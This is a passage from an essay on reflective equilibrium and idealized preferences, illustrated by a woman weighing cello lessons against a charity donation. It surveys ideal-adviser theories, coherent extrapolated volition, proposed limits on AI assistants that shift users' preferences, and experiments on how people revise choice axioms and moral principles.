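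People can agree more without agreeing completely, so Freivogel also checked whether two people could pool their commitments without contradiction. Before reflection, 7 per cent of the pairs could, compared with 31 per cent afterwards. Part of this gain comes from people removing their own inconsistencies, as anyone in full equilibrium has done, rather than from the two moving closer together. Someone whose own commitments are inconsistent can't pool them consistently with anybody's. Reflection also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

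He repeated the simulations with other weights. Similarity in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far two people take the same view of each sentence.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | One start, one end | Two starts, same end | Compatible pairs, before and after | Mean similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
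| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |

The weights hardly affect how often a single starting point leads to a single endpoint, but they matter a good deal for agreement between people. Freivogel attributes the agreement to systematicity, which rules out many clumsy theories that people might otherwise disagree about. The rows with a faithfulness weight of 0.10 only partly support him. In those rows, raising the systematicity weight from 0.20 to 0.35 makes little difference, and compatibility increases greatly only at 0.55.

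In a second experiment, he took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, but with only 22 different results. Reflection therefore eliminated most combinations of views, but it did not eliminate any single view. For every sentence in all 30 sets, some full equilibria included the sentence and others included its denial. The results from a single starting point included both the affirmation and the denial of every sentence in only 8 of 30,879 simulations.

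Freivogel concludes that several positions may be equally justified, each relative to a person's starting commitments, the arguments she accepts and the weights she uses. He thinks people should state all of these when they report an equilibrium. He also suggests that people should reconsider their views when they learn that others have reached very different ones. His simulated people could not do this because they never meet. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built another model, in which every individual was sure to reach equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a few equilibria.

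This pluralism is easier to accept between people than within one person. Nadia and her friend can each act on their own equilibrium if they reach different ones. But if Nadia herself could reach two, one approving of the lessons and one condemning them, she couldn't act on both with the same £950.

### What she thinks about first

Philosophers such as Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson have argued that the order in which a person adjusts her views can change which views she ends up with. Freivogel's simulations can't really test this, because the simulated person compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at each step, so her path can vary only when options tie. A real person has to change a few views at a time.

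Nadia's case shows how order could matter. The alternative to strict equal concern there was the principle that people should look after whoever they are best placed to help. This principle supports both the lessons and giving to strangers. Suppose she uses the weights in the table's top row and adds a new sentence to her list only after reaching equilibrium on the old ones.

If she considers equal concern first, she adopts it as her theory and decides that the lessons were wrong. When she then considers the rival principle, it contradicts three things she now believes, so she rejects it. If she instead sets equal concern aside and starts with the rival principle, she adopts that, and her verdict on the lessons fits it. When she returns to equal concern, it conflicts with her other beliefs, so she gives it up. Both routes end in full equilibrium, with the same overall score.

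She made no mistake of logic on either route, and she wasn't tired or distracted. Each principle, once adopted, changed the evidence against which she judged the next one. She could avoid this effect by considering both principles from the start, as the advice to seek a wide equilibrium suggests, but then they tie, as they did before. A fuller list of moral principles would probably break this tie, but nobody can draw up a complete list before starting to think.

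### What she would want if she knew everything

Perhaps order matters only because Nadia is an ordinary person who reads one book at a time and forgets most of it. Many philosophers have proposed looking past such limits by idealization, so that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were fully informed and rational. Writing with a co-author on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 traces the idea back at least to Sidgwick. The basic case for it is that people can want something only because they are mistaken about it. Someone who thinks a glass of bleach is water may want to drink it, but he wouldn't if he knew what it was.

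But a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but his fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Connie Rosati calls such accounts ideal-adviser theories. Nadia's ideal adviser would know exactly what the money could do for the stranger, what the cello would come to mean to her daughter, and what it would be like to live with either choice.

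David Velleman doubted that there is only one way of being fully informed. In "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), he criticized Richard Brandt's proposal that a person's good depends on what she would want after repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts. Velleman pointed out that a person can picture the same facts in different ways, and that how she pictures them can affect what she wants. Nadia could learn of the stranger's illness from a photograph, a medical chart or a handwritten letter from him. All three might be accurate, but the letter might move her far more than the chart.

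In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel objected that a person can judge some lives properly only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to judge another without bias. The best an adviser could do would be to live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and recover all the memories at the end. Suppose Nadia's adviser has spent forty years as a childless doctor in refugee camps and forty as a mother who never missed a concert. When the memories come back, she sees both lives as someone who has lived both, a perspective that neither the doctor nor the mother had.

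Sobel added that the process might drive the adviser mad. Or she might decide, having known near-perfection, that someone as limited as the actual Nadia would be better off dead, much as people may judge life after a severe brain injury only by comparing it with life before.

Rosati argued in 1995 that even a coherent adviser might lack authority. To understand all of a person's options, the adviser may need feelings that the person doesn't have. In an example from Kurt Norlin's review of her article, a tactless man's adviser must feel the hurt that he causes his friends, but the man himself may have no empathy and no interest in what an empathetic version of him would want. Rosati then questioned whether the adviser is coherent at all. To appreciate fully both a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, the adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that she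 had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin thought Rosati had shown the adviser to be very hard to imagine, but not impossible. He also noted that her arguments apply only to advisers who know everything. He suggested that Rosati might accept a theory in which "fully informed" meant knowing all that the person herself is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997) instead defended full information against Rosati by counting a person's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of her motivations. Nadia's adviser would then start from motivations that include her wish to be more moved by strangers.

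These objections are strongest when a choice would make someone a different person. Nadia's adviser can find out whether the girl would practise, or whether the treatment works, without living two lifetimes. But if Nadia wants to know how much devotion should count against the relief of suffering for the rest of her life, she is asking partly what sort of person to become, and Sobel and Rosati found no neutral point of view from which to answer that.

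### Who sets the ideal conditions?

Even if the adviser is possible, somebody still has to say what makes her ideal. Carlsmith (2021), who had leaned towards defining value by idealization, takes up this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*. He points out that if facts can't settle what a person should want for its own sake, knowing *all* the facts won't settle it either. A fully informed Nadia would still have to decide between her daughter and the stranger.

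Philosophers therefore add further conditions, such as vivid imagination, empathy, calm or consistency, each of which may favour some values over others. An adviser who vividly imagines every sick person the charity treats will probably lean towards the donation, while one who reviews the figures calmly may find that neither the appeal nor the concert moves her much. If Nadia prefers the calm adviser, that is itself a meta-preference, so she has to settle a question at the highest level before the method can settle one at a lower level.

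She could rely on her actual preferences about the ideal conditions for reflection, but Carlsmith sees several difficulties with this. She may be as divided about the conditions as she is about the lessons. It is also unclear why this preference should take priority over her others merely because it is about them. Watson made much the same complaint against Frankfurt. And if her present preference defines the ideal, she can't be wrong about it, yet she might well change her mind if she learned that her favourite kind of reflection would end her love for her daughter.

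Alternatively, she could ask which conditions she would choose if she were idealized. But to say what "idealized" means, she would have to either assume some conditions or ask the same question again. She might look for a procedure that the person it produces would approve of, but this test is far too easy to pass. If Nadia spent a month on a hospital ward, she might say that only such a month can show a person what matters, but she might say the same about a month at home with her daughter if she had spent it there instead.

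A vote among many ideal selves doesn't remove the circularity. The philosopher Alex Horne considers this solution and several possible voting rules. Suppose there are nine ideal Nadias, who may score the options differently from the actual Nadia.

| Ideal Nadias | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Lessons | Split the money | Donation |
| Three | Donation | Split the money | Lessons |
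| Two | Split the money | Donation | Lessons |

If the option with the most first choices wins, Nadia pays for the lessons. If the two leading options go to a run-off, the donation beats the lessons by five votes to four. If each Nadia gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, splitting the money wins with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. The nine could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote too.

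### Would the ideal selves agree?

The choice of conditions wouldn't matter if every reasonable choice led to the same answer. Michael Smith once argued, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), for the stronger claim that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He allowed for differences of taste by treating them, such as a fondness for the cello, as part of the circumstances. As evidence, he cited the agreement that moral argument has tended to produce over time. If he was right, all of Nadia's ideal selves would agree with one another, and with her friend's.

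Sobel replied in "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999) that Smith had given no good reason to expect this. The historical evidence is thin. People who come to agree after arguing may do so because they had similar upbringings, and none of them was fully rational. Agreement that slavery is wrong is also weak evidence that rational people would agree on how much a child's music matters.

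Partial agreement is more plausible. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and he thinks he could reasonably trust a judgment that nearly all of them shared. Nearly all of Nadia's possible ideal selves might agree that it doesn't matter whether her daughter outplays the neighbours' children, and that a fraudulent charity should get nothing, but still disagree about the lessons.

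In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this kind of agreement part of coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for instructing a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would do so where those wishes cohere. According to a comment on the LessWrong article, the basic procedure is for the AI to build an accurate model of how a person makes decisions, replace the person's false beliefs with its own better information, and run the model again. In the bleach case, the AI would then bring water.

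That case is easy because the person already wants water and is wrong only about the glass. Nadia isn't wrong about what the lessons cost or what the charity does. Yudkowsky's definition also requires extrapolating wishes "as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI must use people's meta-preferences to decide how to work out their preferences. If Nadia's meta-preferences conflict too, the clause gives the AI no single instruction.

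crazy88 defends the proposal against part of this criticism. A definition of value has to give a clear answer in every case, whereas Yudkowsky needed only a procedure accurate enough to make things go well. An AI could simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade like members of a parliament. No member would need to live several lives and forget them, so Sobel's worries about amnesia don't apply. But no member could compare her own life with all the others either, and somebody has to allot the seats. If most paths of development would drive Nadia mad, choosing members at random would put the mad ones in charge.

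Even a good parliament of this sort might mainly prevent disasters. That would be valuable in an AI with great power, and it may be all that Yudkowsky's proposal requires. But it might not give Nadia the advice she was hoping for about £950, because her ideal selves may split almost evenly on that question.

### Choosing among ideal selves

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light off one another, but it can't explain their appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would rather have a field of happy puppies. Carlsmith stipulates that he would come to prefer the machines if he went through the process that produced the being. That process might show him something precious, or it might just turn him into somebody else. If ideal selves define value, and different ideal selves want different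 things, he sees no further fact that could settle the disagreement.

Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves are at most advisers, and that the actual person must decide which of them to listen to. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject such a self. On this view, a person partly creates her values by choosing among possible versions of herself, and none of them can make that choice for her.

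Horne reaches a similar position by comparing an ideal self to a trustee. The actual person surveys her ideal selves, picks one, and gives it authority to say what she should do. One might object that the actual person is too ignorant and muddled to be trusted with this choice, which is why philosophers appeal to ideal selves. Horne replies that idealizing has already removed the options that depend on ignorance or muddle. The remaining selves are all equally rational, so it is fine to let the person's own preferences decide between them.

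This is a good defence of choosing, and people do sometimes think this way. A woman may turn down a well-paid job because she doesn't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it. But Nadia still has the same divided values when she surveys her ideal selves. One self gives away a third of her income and sees her daughter perform when she can, while another attends every concert and gives away a twentieth. Nadia may admire both and not know which to pick. Horne accepts that the solution works only if the actual person would respond to the choice in a definite way.

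If she does respond in a definite way, she may feel that one of the selves is who she has wanted to be all along, in which case she has discovered something about her present values. Or she may have no leaning and simply commit herself to one, as Sartre's young Frenchman might have done. She then has an answer, but her reflection didn't lead her to it.

### At what time should endorsement count?

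Nadia also has many selves in a more ordinary sense, because her views will change as she gets older. Sobel raised this as an objection to ideal adviser theories. A fully informed Nadia at forty and a fully informed Nadia at seventy might give conflicting advice, and it seems arbitrary to pick one age. Averaging their advice would require a way to weigh one's advice against the other's.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, deal with this by choosing a time. They are concerned with AI systems that change what their users want, and they propose limits on how such a system may behave. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, judges everything that has happened by the preferences the person has at the end of a chosen period. In their notation, *T* is the end of the period, τ is the whole course of events up to then, and θ_T is the person's preferences at *T*. The system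 may follow a policy only if

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where *D* measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. *D* is high if she can see a readily available change to what happened that she would have preferred.

Suppose an AI budgeting assistant steers Nadia towards paying for the lessons, and set the threshold ε at 0.3. In December, when the charity's appeal arrives, her dissatisfaction is 0.6. Five years later, her daughter loves playing in the youth orchestra, and it has fallen to 0.2. Twenty years later, the cello is in the attic, Nadia has been ill herself, and it has risen to 0.4. The assistant's policy passes if *T* is five years away and fails at either of the other dates. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that endorsement in their sense is relative to the chosen horizon. As alternatives, they mention requiring endorsement throughout some window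 of time or adding up later regret with a discount. The policy would fail the first test if the window included December, and the total in the second would depend on the discount rate.

Choosing a time horizon at least makes the question definite, and some choices are easier to defend than others. A person deciding whether to have an operation could reasonably give little weight to how she will feel the morning after. It is harder to see why Nadia's view of the lessons at forty-five should count for more than her view at sixty, when she remembers more but no longer has a child at home.

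A later self may also endorse a choice because the choice shaped her values. If Nadia pays for the lessons, she may come to care more about music after five years of rehearsals and concerts. If she gives the money away and keeps giving, she may come to care more about strangers after five years of letters from the clinic. In either case, she might sincerely endorse the choice she made, well informed about the life she had led.

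Kanwal and Tran partly address this with a separate cap on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences compared with a baseline, meaning how those preferences would have developed under some other policy. They note that the right baseline varies, so a tutoring system might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. The cap could stop the assistant from talking Nadia into a passion for the cello, but it doesn't cover what she learns to love by sitting through her daughter's concerts. The baseline isn't neutral either, because without the assistant's advice she would have spent the autumn listening to the music teacher and the winter reading appeals from the charity.

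## What do people do when shown that their values conflict?

Thought experiments and simulations suggest where Nadia's reflection might lead, but they don't show what people do when they learn that they have broken a rule they accept. Economists have studied this with gambles, because it is easy to identify exactly when a choice between gambles breaks a rule. Psychologists have studied it with moral principles and cases more like hers.

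### Breaking a rule one has accepted

Nielsen and Rehbeck studied whether people violate choice axioms on purpose. They count a violation as a mistake if the person would not keep it once she understood what the axiom and her choices implied. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

Two of the six axioms were transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dominance requires a person to choose a gamble if, for any given prize, it gives her a better chance of winning something better than that prize. Independence requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after each is mixed with the same third gamble. Branch independence requires that her preference between two gambles stay the same when a part they share is replaced with another shared part. Consistency requires her to make the same choice when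 she is offered the same pair again.

Participants first saw each axiom as a diagram, in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. They could have the axiom determine their choice or choose for themselves, and this decision could affect how much real money they received. If transitivity was selected for payment, someone who had accepted it and had picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Someone who wanted to follow an axiom only some of the time was therefore better off rejecting it.

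To check whether participants would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered them the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to someone who picked A over B and B over C. Participants accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent.

They then made 33 choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the axioms. One set used these three gambles, each of which pays nothing if it loses:

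| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | $10 | $2.00 |
| Grey | 40% | $6 | $2.40 |
| White | 20% | $7 | $1.40 |

Suppose Nadia picks black when she can have black, grey or white, but grey when she can have only black or grey. Her choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. She would never have taken white, which is plainly worse than black, but having it as an option may have made black look good.

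Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. They broke an axiom 30 per cent of the time when they had accepted it and 24 per cent of the time when they had rejected it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the last stage, participants saw each clash between a rule they had accepted and their own choices on one screen. They were told only that following the rule would have led to different choices. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do nothing, and any revised answer could determine their pay. The table shows the percentage of violations handled in each way, leaving out the few cases in which people did something else, such as changing their choices but still breaking the rule.

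| Rule | Violations | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

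When people resolved a conflict between an axiom and one of their choices, they usually kept the axiom and changed the choice. When the rule was the opposite of an axiom, they more often dropped the rule, so they weren't simply following any rule they were shown.

Participants left more than a third of the violations unchanged. Some of them were probably tired. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33 per cent of clashes unchanged at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. Others may have been content with the clash. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler's view that a person can side with a rule in one case and with her own choice in another, without giving up either in general.

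A follow-up with 500 people online tested only the independence axiom. This time, participants were no more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite (31 per cent of violations in each case). They also answered ten puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who scored below average changed their gambles about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36 per cent against 17), while those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27 per cent against 30). So participants who were better at questioning their first thoughts were no more likely to side with the axiom.

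One participant said the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". If that is typical, some people may have used the rule to settle a question on which they had no firm preference.

### Does the result hold up?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data from the 110 students. They objected that the original analysis treated several choices by one person as if they came from different people, and gave more weight to axioms with more gambles. They instead calculated the share of violations each person corrected, and used it to compare axioms with their opposites. Across all the axioms together, people still corrected violations of the axioms more often than violations of the opposites. When the axioms were examined separately, the difference was clear only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

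Their explanation is that dominance, independence and branch independence are harder to grasp because they involve mixtures of gambles, so people may not see what they did wrong even with the rule in front of them. This doesn't explain the result for consistency, which is arguably the simplest rule. But the evidence that participants didn't regard their violations of consistency as mistakes is weak, because they corrected 79 per cent of them, and so few people accepted the opposite rule that there were only seven violations of it to compare with.

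In March 2025 the same team tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives, in a new online experiment with 451 Americans and a preregistered analysis. People who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. This confirms the original finding for this axiom, though the effect was smaller, with a standardised difference of 0.5 compared with 1.3 in the laboratory.

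In the same experiment, 78 per cent of people accepted the axiom, but 51 per cent accepted its opposite, a rule that would reverse their own choice whenever an unwanted option disappeared. At least 29 per cent must have accepted both. Many of these people can't have understood what they were agreeing to, so it is hard to treat their later revisions as a considered return to principle.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the axioms look too appealing, because it set them against absurd opposites and illustrated them with coloured circles that gave people no reason to reject them. They removed the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and showed the gambles in a way that let people see what they might miss. They let everyone reconsider every choice, including people who had never accepted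 the axiom.

Here is one of their gambles. The computer draws a number from 1 to 100, which decides the payout of both options.

| Option | Numbers 1–18 | Numbers 19–38 | Numbers 39–80 | Numbers 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so dominance requires taking the first. But if the number 90 comes up, somebody who took the first option gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. Someone who expects to mind this very much may prefer the second option and see nothing wrong with her choice.

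Among 237 students in Bonn, acceptance of the axioms ranged from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence, with transitivity at 68 per cent and consistency at 54. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

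Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and Nielsen and Rehbeck's comes down to whom to count. In about seven in ten of the intentional violations, the person had turned the axiom down at the start and never changed her mind. These cases are good evidence against the claim that everybody really wants to obey the axioms, but they aren't conflicts between a person's values, because she never accepted the rule she broke.

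When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had first accepted the axiom, and so had such a conflict, the share of violations that were intentional fell to 13 per cent for dominance and to a little under half for transitivity and consistency. For branch independence it was still 62.5 per cent. So people who break a rule they have accepted often side with the rule, but for axioms other than dominance the split is close to even.

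The layout also affected choices. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 students the same gambles with each option's prizes listed in order of size. None of them violated dominance, whereas 52 per cent of the earlier participants had done so at least once with the layouts that showed what they might miss. For the other three axioms, intentional violations still far outnumbered mistakes.

### An argument for each side

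Independence has the longest history of dispute. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put a pair of choices to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice relied on a closely related rule, the sure-thing principle. Savage later set out choices of this kind as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
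| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because gamble 1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 because a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Under the sure-thing principle, a person choosing between two gambles should ignore any tickets that pay the same in both. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4, so anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

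Savage at first made the popular choices, but after drawing up the table he switched to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there was no error, since certainty is a good reason to choose gamble 1 and neither gamble in the other pair offers it. Mongin emphasises in *The Allais paradox* (2019) that Allais meant his example as an argument about how a rational person should choose, not as an observation about how people do choose.

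In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make choices like these, read an argument against their own choices, and choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern afterwards. The choices were hypothetical and the group was very small, but Herweg and colleagues point out that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result by modern standards.

Humphrey and Kruse had 147 students make choices for real money. Those who had broken the principle then read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. After reading, 32 of the 60 who had broken the principle followed it, and 33 of the 87 who had followed it broke it, so the total number breaking it rose from 60 to 61.

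Some of these students might have switched simply because they were choosing a second time. Savage's argument also persuaded more of its readers, 53 per cent against 38 per cent for Allais's. Still, the result is a problem for the view that people show what they really want when they revise a choice after hearing an argument. By that standard, 32 students really wanted to follow the principle and 33 really wanted to break it, and most of them might have shown the opposite if they had first chosen the other way.

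### When the case defeats the principle

People seem to revise moral principles more readily than choice axioms. Participants in Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel's "A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision" (2015) strongly endorsed the principle that in matters of life and death one should do whatever saves the most lives. They then read a dilemma in which nearly everybody judges that doing so would be wrong. Afterwards they agreed with the principle less, and the change was still present several hours later.

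These participants kept their judgment and weakened the rule, unlike people choosing between gambles, who mostly changed their choice to fit the rule if they changed anything. The most likely reason is that both groups gave up whatever they were less sure of. Few people have convictions about a 20 per cent chance of $10, but almost everyone is sure that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for his organs. Nadia is confident about the lessons, so if she is like these participants, she will end up a little less attached to equal concern.

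Someone whose agreement with a principle drops from strong to moderate may not be consistent, though, because she still accepts it and it contradicts her verdict. To remove the contradiction, she would have to say which cases the principle no longer covers, and a lower rating doesn't show that she has done so.

Judgments about cases also depend on what a person was thinking about just before. In "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral scenarios to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. One pair came from the trolley problem. People who first consider pushing the man off the bridge tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly. Alex Wiegmann, Yasmina Okan and Jonas Nagel found in the same year that considering the diversion first does little to make pushing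 seem more acceptable.

The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked them about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. A person who has just judged the two trolley cases alike has less reason to accept this doctrine, and the philosophers' acceptance of it varied with the order in which they had read the cases. Each of them may have sensibly chosen a principle that fit their judgments, but those judgments had already been shifted by the order of the cases, which none of them would have defended as a reason.

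In a second study, published in 2015 and again involving several hundred philosophers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more careful reflection would reduce the effects of order and wording. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the scenario. The effects were no smaller for these participants, nor for philosophers who said that they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. The simulations of reflective equilibrium could hardly test whether order matters, but in real people it does, at least for these cases. These are average effects, though, and plenty of individuals would have answered the same way in either order.

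Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg went further and altered their participants' answers. In "Lifting the Veil of Morality" (2012), 160 volunteers filled in a survey of moral opinions on a clipboard. Some rated broad principles and others rated issues then in the news. When they turned back to the first page, a strip of paper carrying two of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that an act could be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now seemed to have agreed that such an act could not be permissible.

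The experimenter then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and about half at least once argued plainly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

They may have just been polite, or they may have misread the statement and defended a position they would soon drop. Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and two colleagues addressed this in 2018 with political opinions. They altered some answers given by 140 people, who corrected only about half of the alterations. When the participants later rated the same issues again, their own opinions had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there after a week. It was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for the answers they had supposedly given. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

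Suppose Nadia's friend misremembers their conversation and asks her why she thinks the lessons were a mistake. She will probably correct him, since she has thought about the lessons for months. But she is much less sure what she thinks about the family holiday. If he misreports her opinion of that, she may defend the view he attributes to her, explaining why the holiday was wrong, and believe it a little more by the time she finishes.

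Even honest reasons can have this effect. Gregory Maio and James Olson argued in "Values as Truisms" (1998) that people share values such as equality and helpfulness so widely, and question them so seldom, that they have few arguments for them. Students who were asked to write down their reasons for holding such values then changed their ratings of how important the values were, unless they had received supporting arguments beforehand. In 2003 Maio and Olson reported with Mark Bernard that people who had already worked through arguments about equality were harder to talk out of valuing it. Reflection therefore seems most disruptive the first time. If Nadia has accepted since she was nine that everyone's suffering counts equally but has never had to say why, her first attempt to do so could change how much she cares about it.

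### Finding a preference or making one

When someone revises a choice or a principle, she may be discovering what she wanted all along or forming a new preference. The best support for the discovery view comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), in which 596 Cornell students made hypothetical investments for retirement.

The students saw the same investments described in several ways. A plan might appear on one screen as a 50 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, which had its own 50 per cent chance of a large income, and on another as a single 25 per cent chance of that income. When a student chose differently on the two screens, Benjamin and colleagues showed her both and asked whether the situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. They also asked about pairs on which the student had been consistent, to find out how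 often people change an answer just because someone questions it.

The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46 per cent of their inconsistent pairs and 2 per cent of their consistent ones. When their choices were circular, they agreed to put the options in order 73 per cent of the time. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and circular choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

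Benjamin and colleagues compared the first version of their procedure to Rawls's reflective equilibrium. The researchers recognized that students might remove an inconsistency only because they disliked being asked about it. If so, a student might settle on quite different choices in the first and second sessions. The share of choices that matched across the two sessions rose from 68.1 per cent before any reconsideration to 72.2 per cent afterwards. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, it rose from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent.

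So two long sessions of reflection brought people only slightly closer to one set of preferences. Even the students who saw the same sums still chose differently more than a fifth of the time. They had become far more consistent within each session, but not much more consistent between sessions. This is roughly what we would expect if they had firm preferences about some of the investments and made up the rest as they went along.

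When asked why they had revised a choice, the students said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 per cent of the time they picked the answer "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as accepting the axiom. They think the students who gave the second answer had come to understand their preferences better. Taken at face value, though, those students were reporting a new preference.

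Students broke one rule about as often at the end (14.2 per cent of the time) as at the start (13.9 per cent). The rule is that an option a person has already passed up should not affect her later choices. But someone who has turned down a safe investment may sensibly feel differently about later risks, because she knows what she could have had.

An experiment by Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak (2004) shows how a person might form a preference without noticing. The researchers asked students how much they valued various features of a job, such as the pay and the commute, and then had them choose between two job offers. Putting one of the jobs in an attractive location made the students favour it, and also changed how they rated features unrelated to location. They now cared more about the favoured job's strengths and less about its weaknesses. They ended up with coherent preferences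 and a clear choice, much as Thagard and Millgram's network does when it settles, but the weights had changed to fit the choice. If a new concert hall opened near her office, Nadia might similarly come to think that devotion had always deserved a weight of 0.8.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the first reading on principle. In "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016), they criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as distorted signals of consistent underlying preferences. On this view, a person is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and researchers could learn what the agent wants by removing the errors the shell causes. Infante and his co-authors reply that nobody has explained how this inner agent is supposed to work or given any psychological evidence that it exists.

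They imagine a man called Joe who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. An economist may say that one of these choices is an error, but Joe needn't have any false beliefs about cake or fruit, and he hasn't made a mistake in reasoning. Even with unlimited attention, memory and self-control, he might still find the cake more tempting when it is in front of him. He could reason perfectly about what follows from his desires and still be unable to work out which desire is the real one, if the desires themselves vary with the display. Similarly, somebody might pick the black gamble when the white one is on offer and the grey one when it isn't. She knows all the odds, and there may be no fact about whether she truly prefers black or grey.

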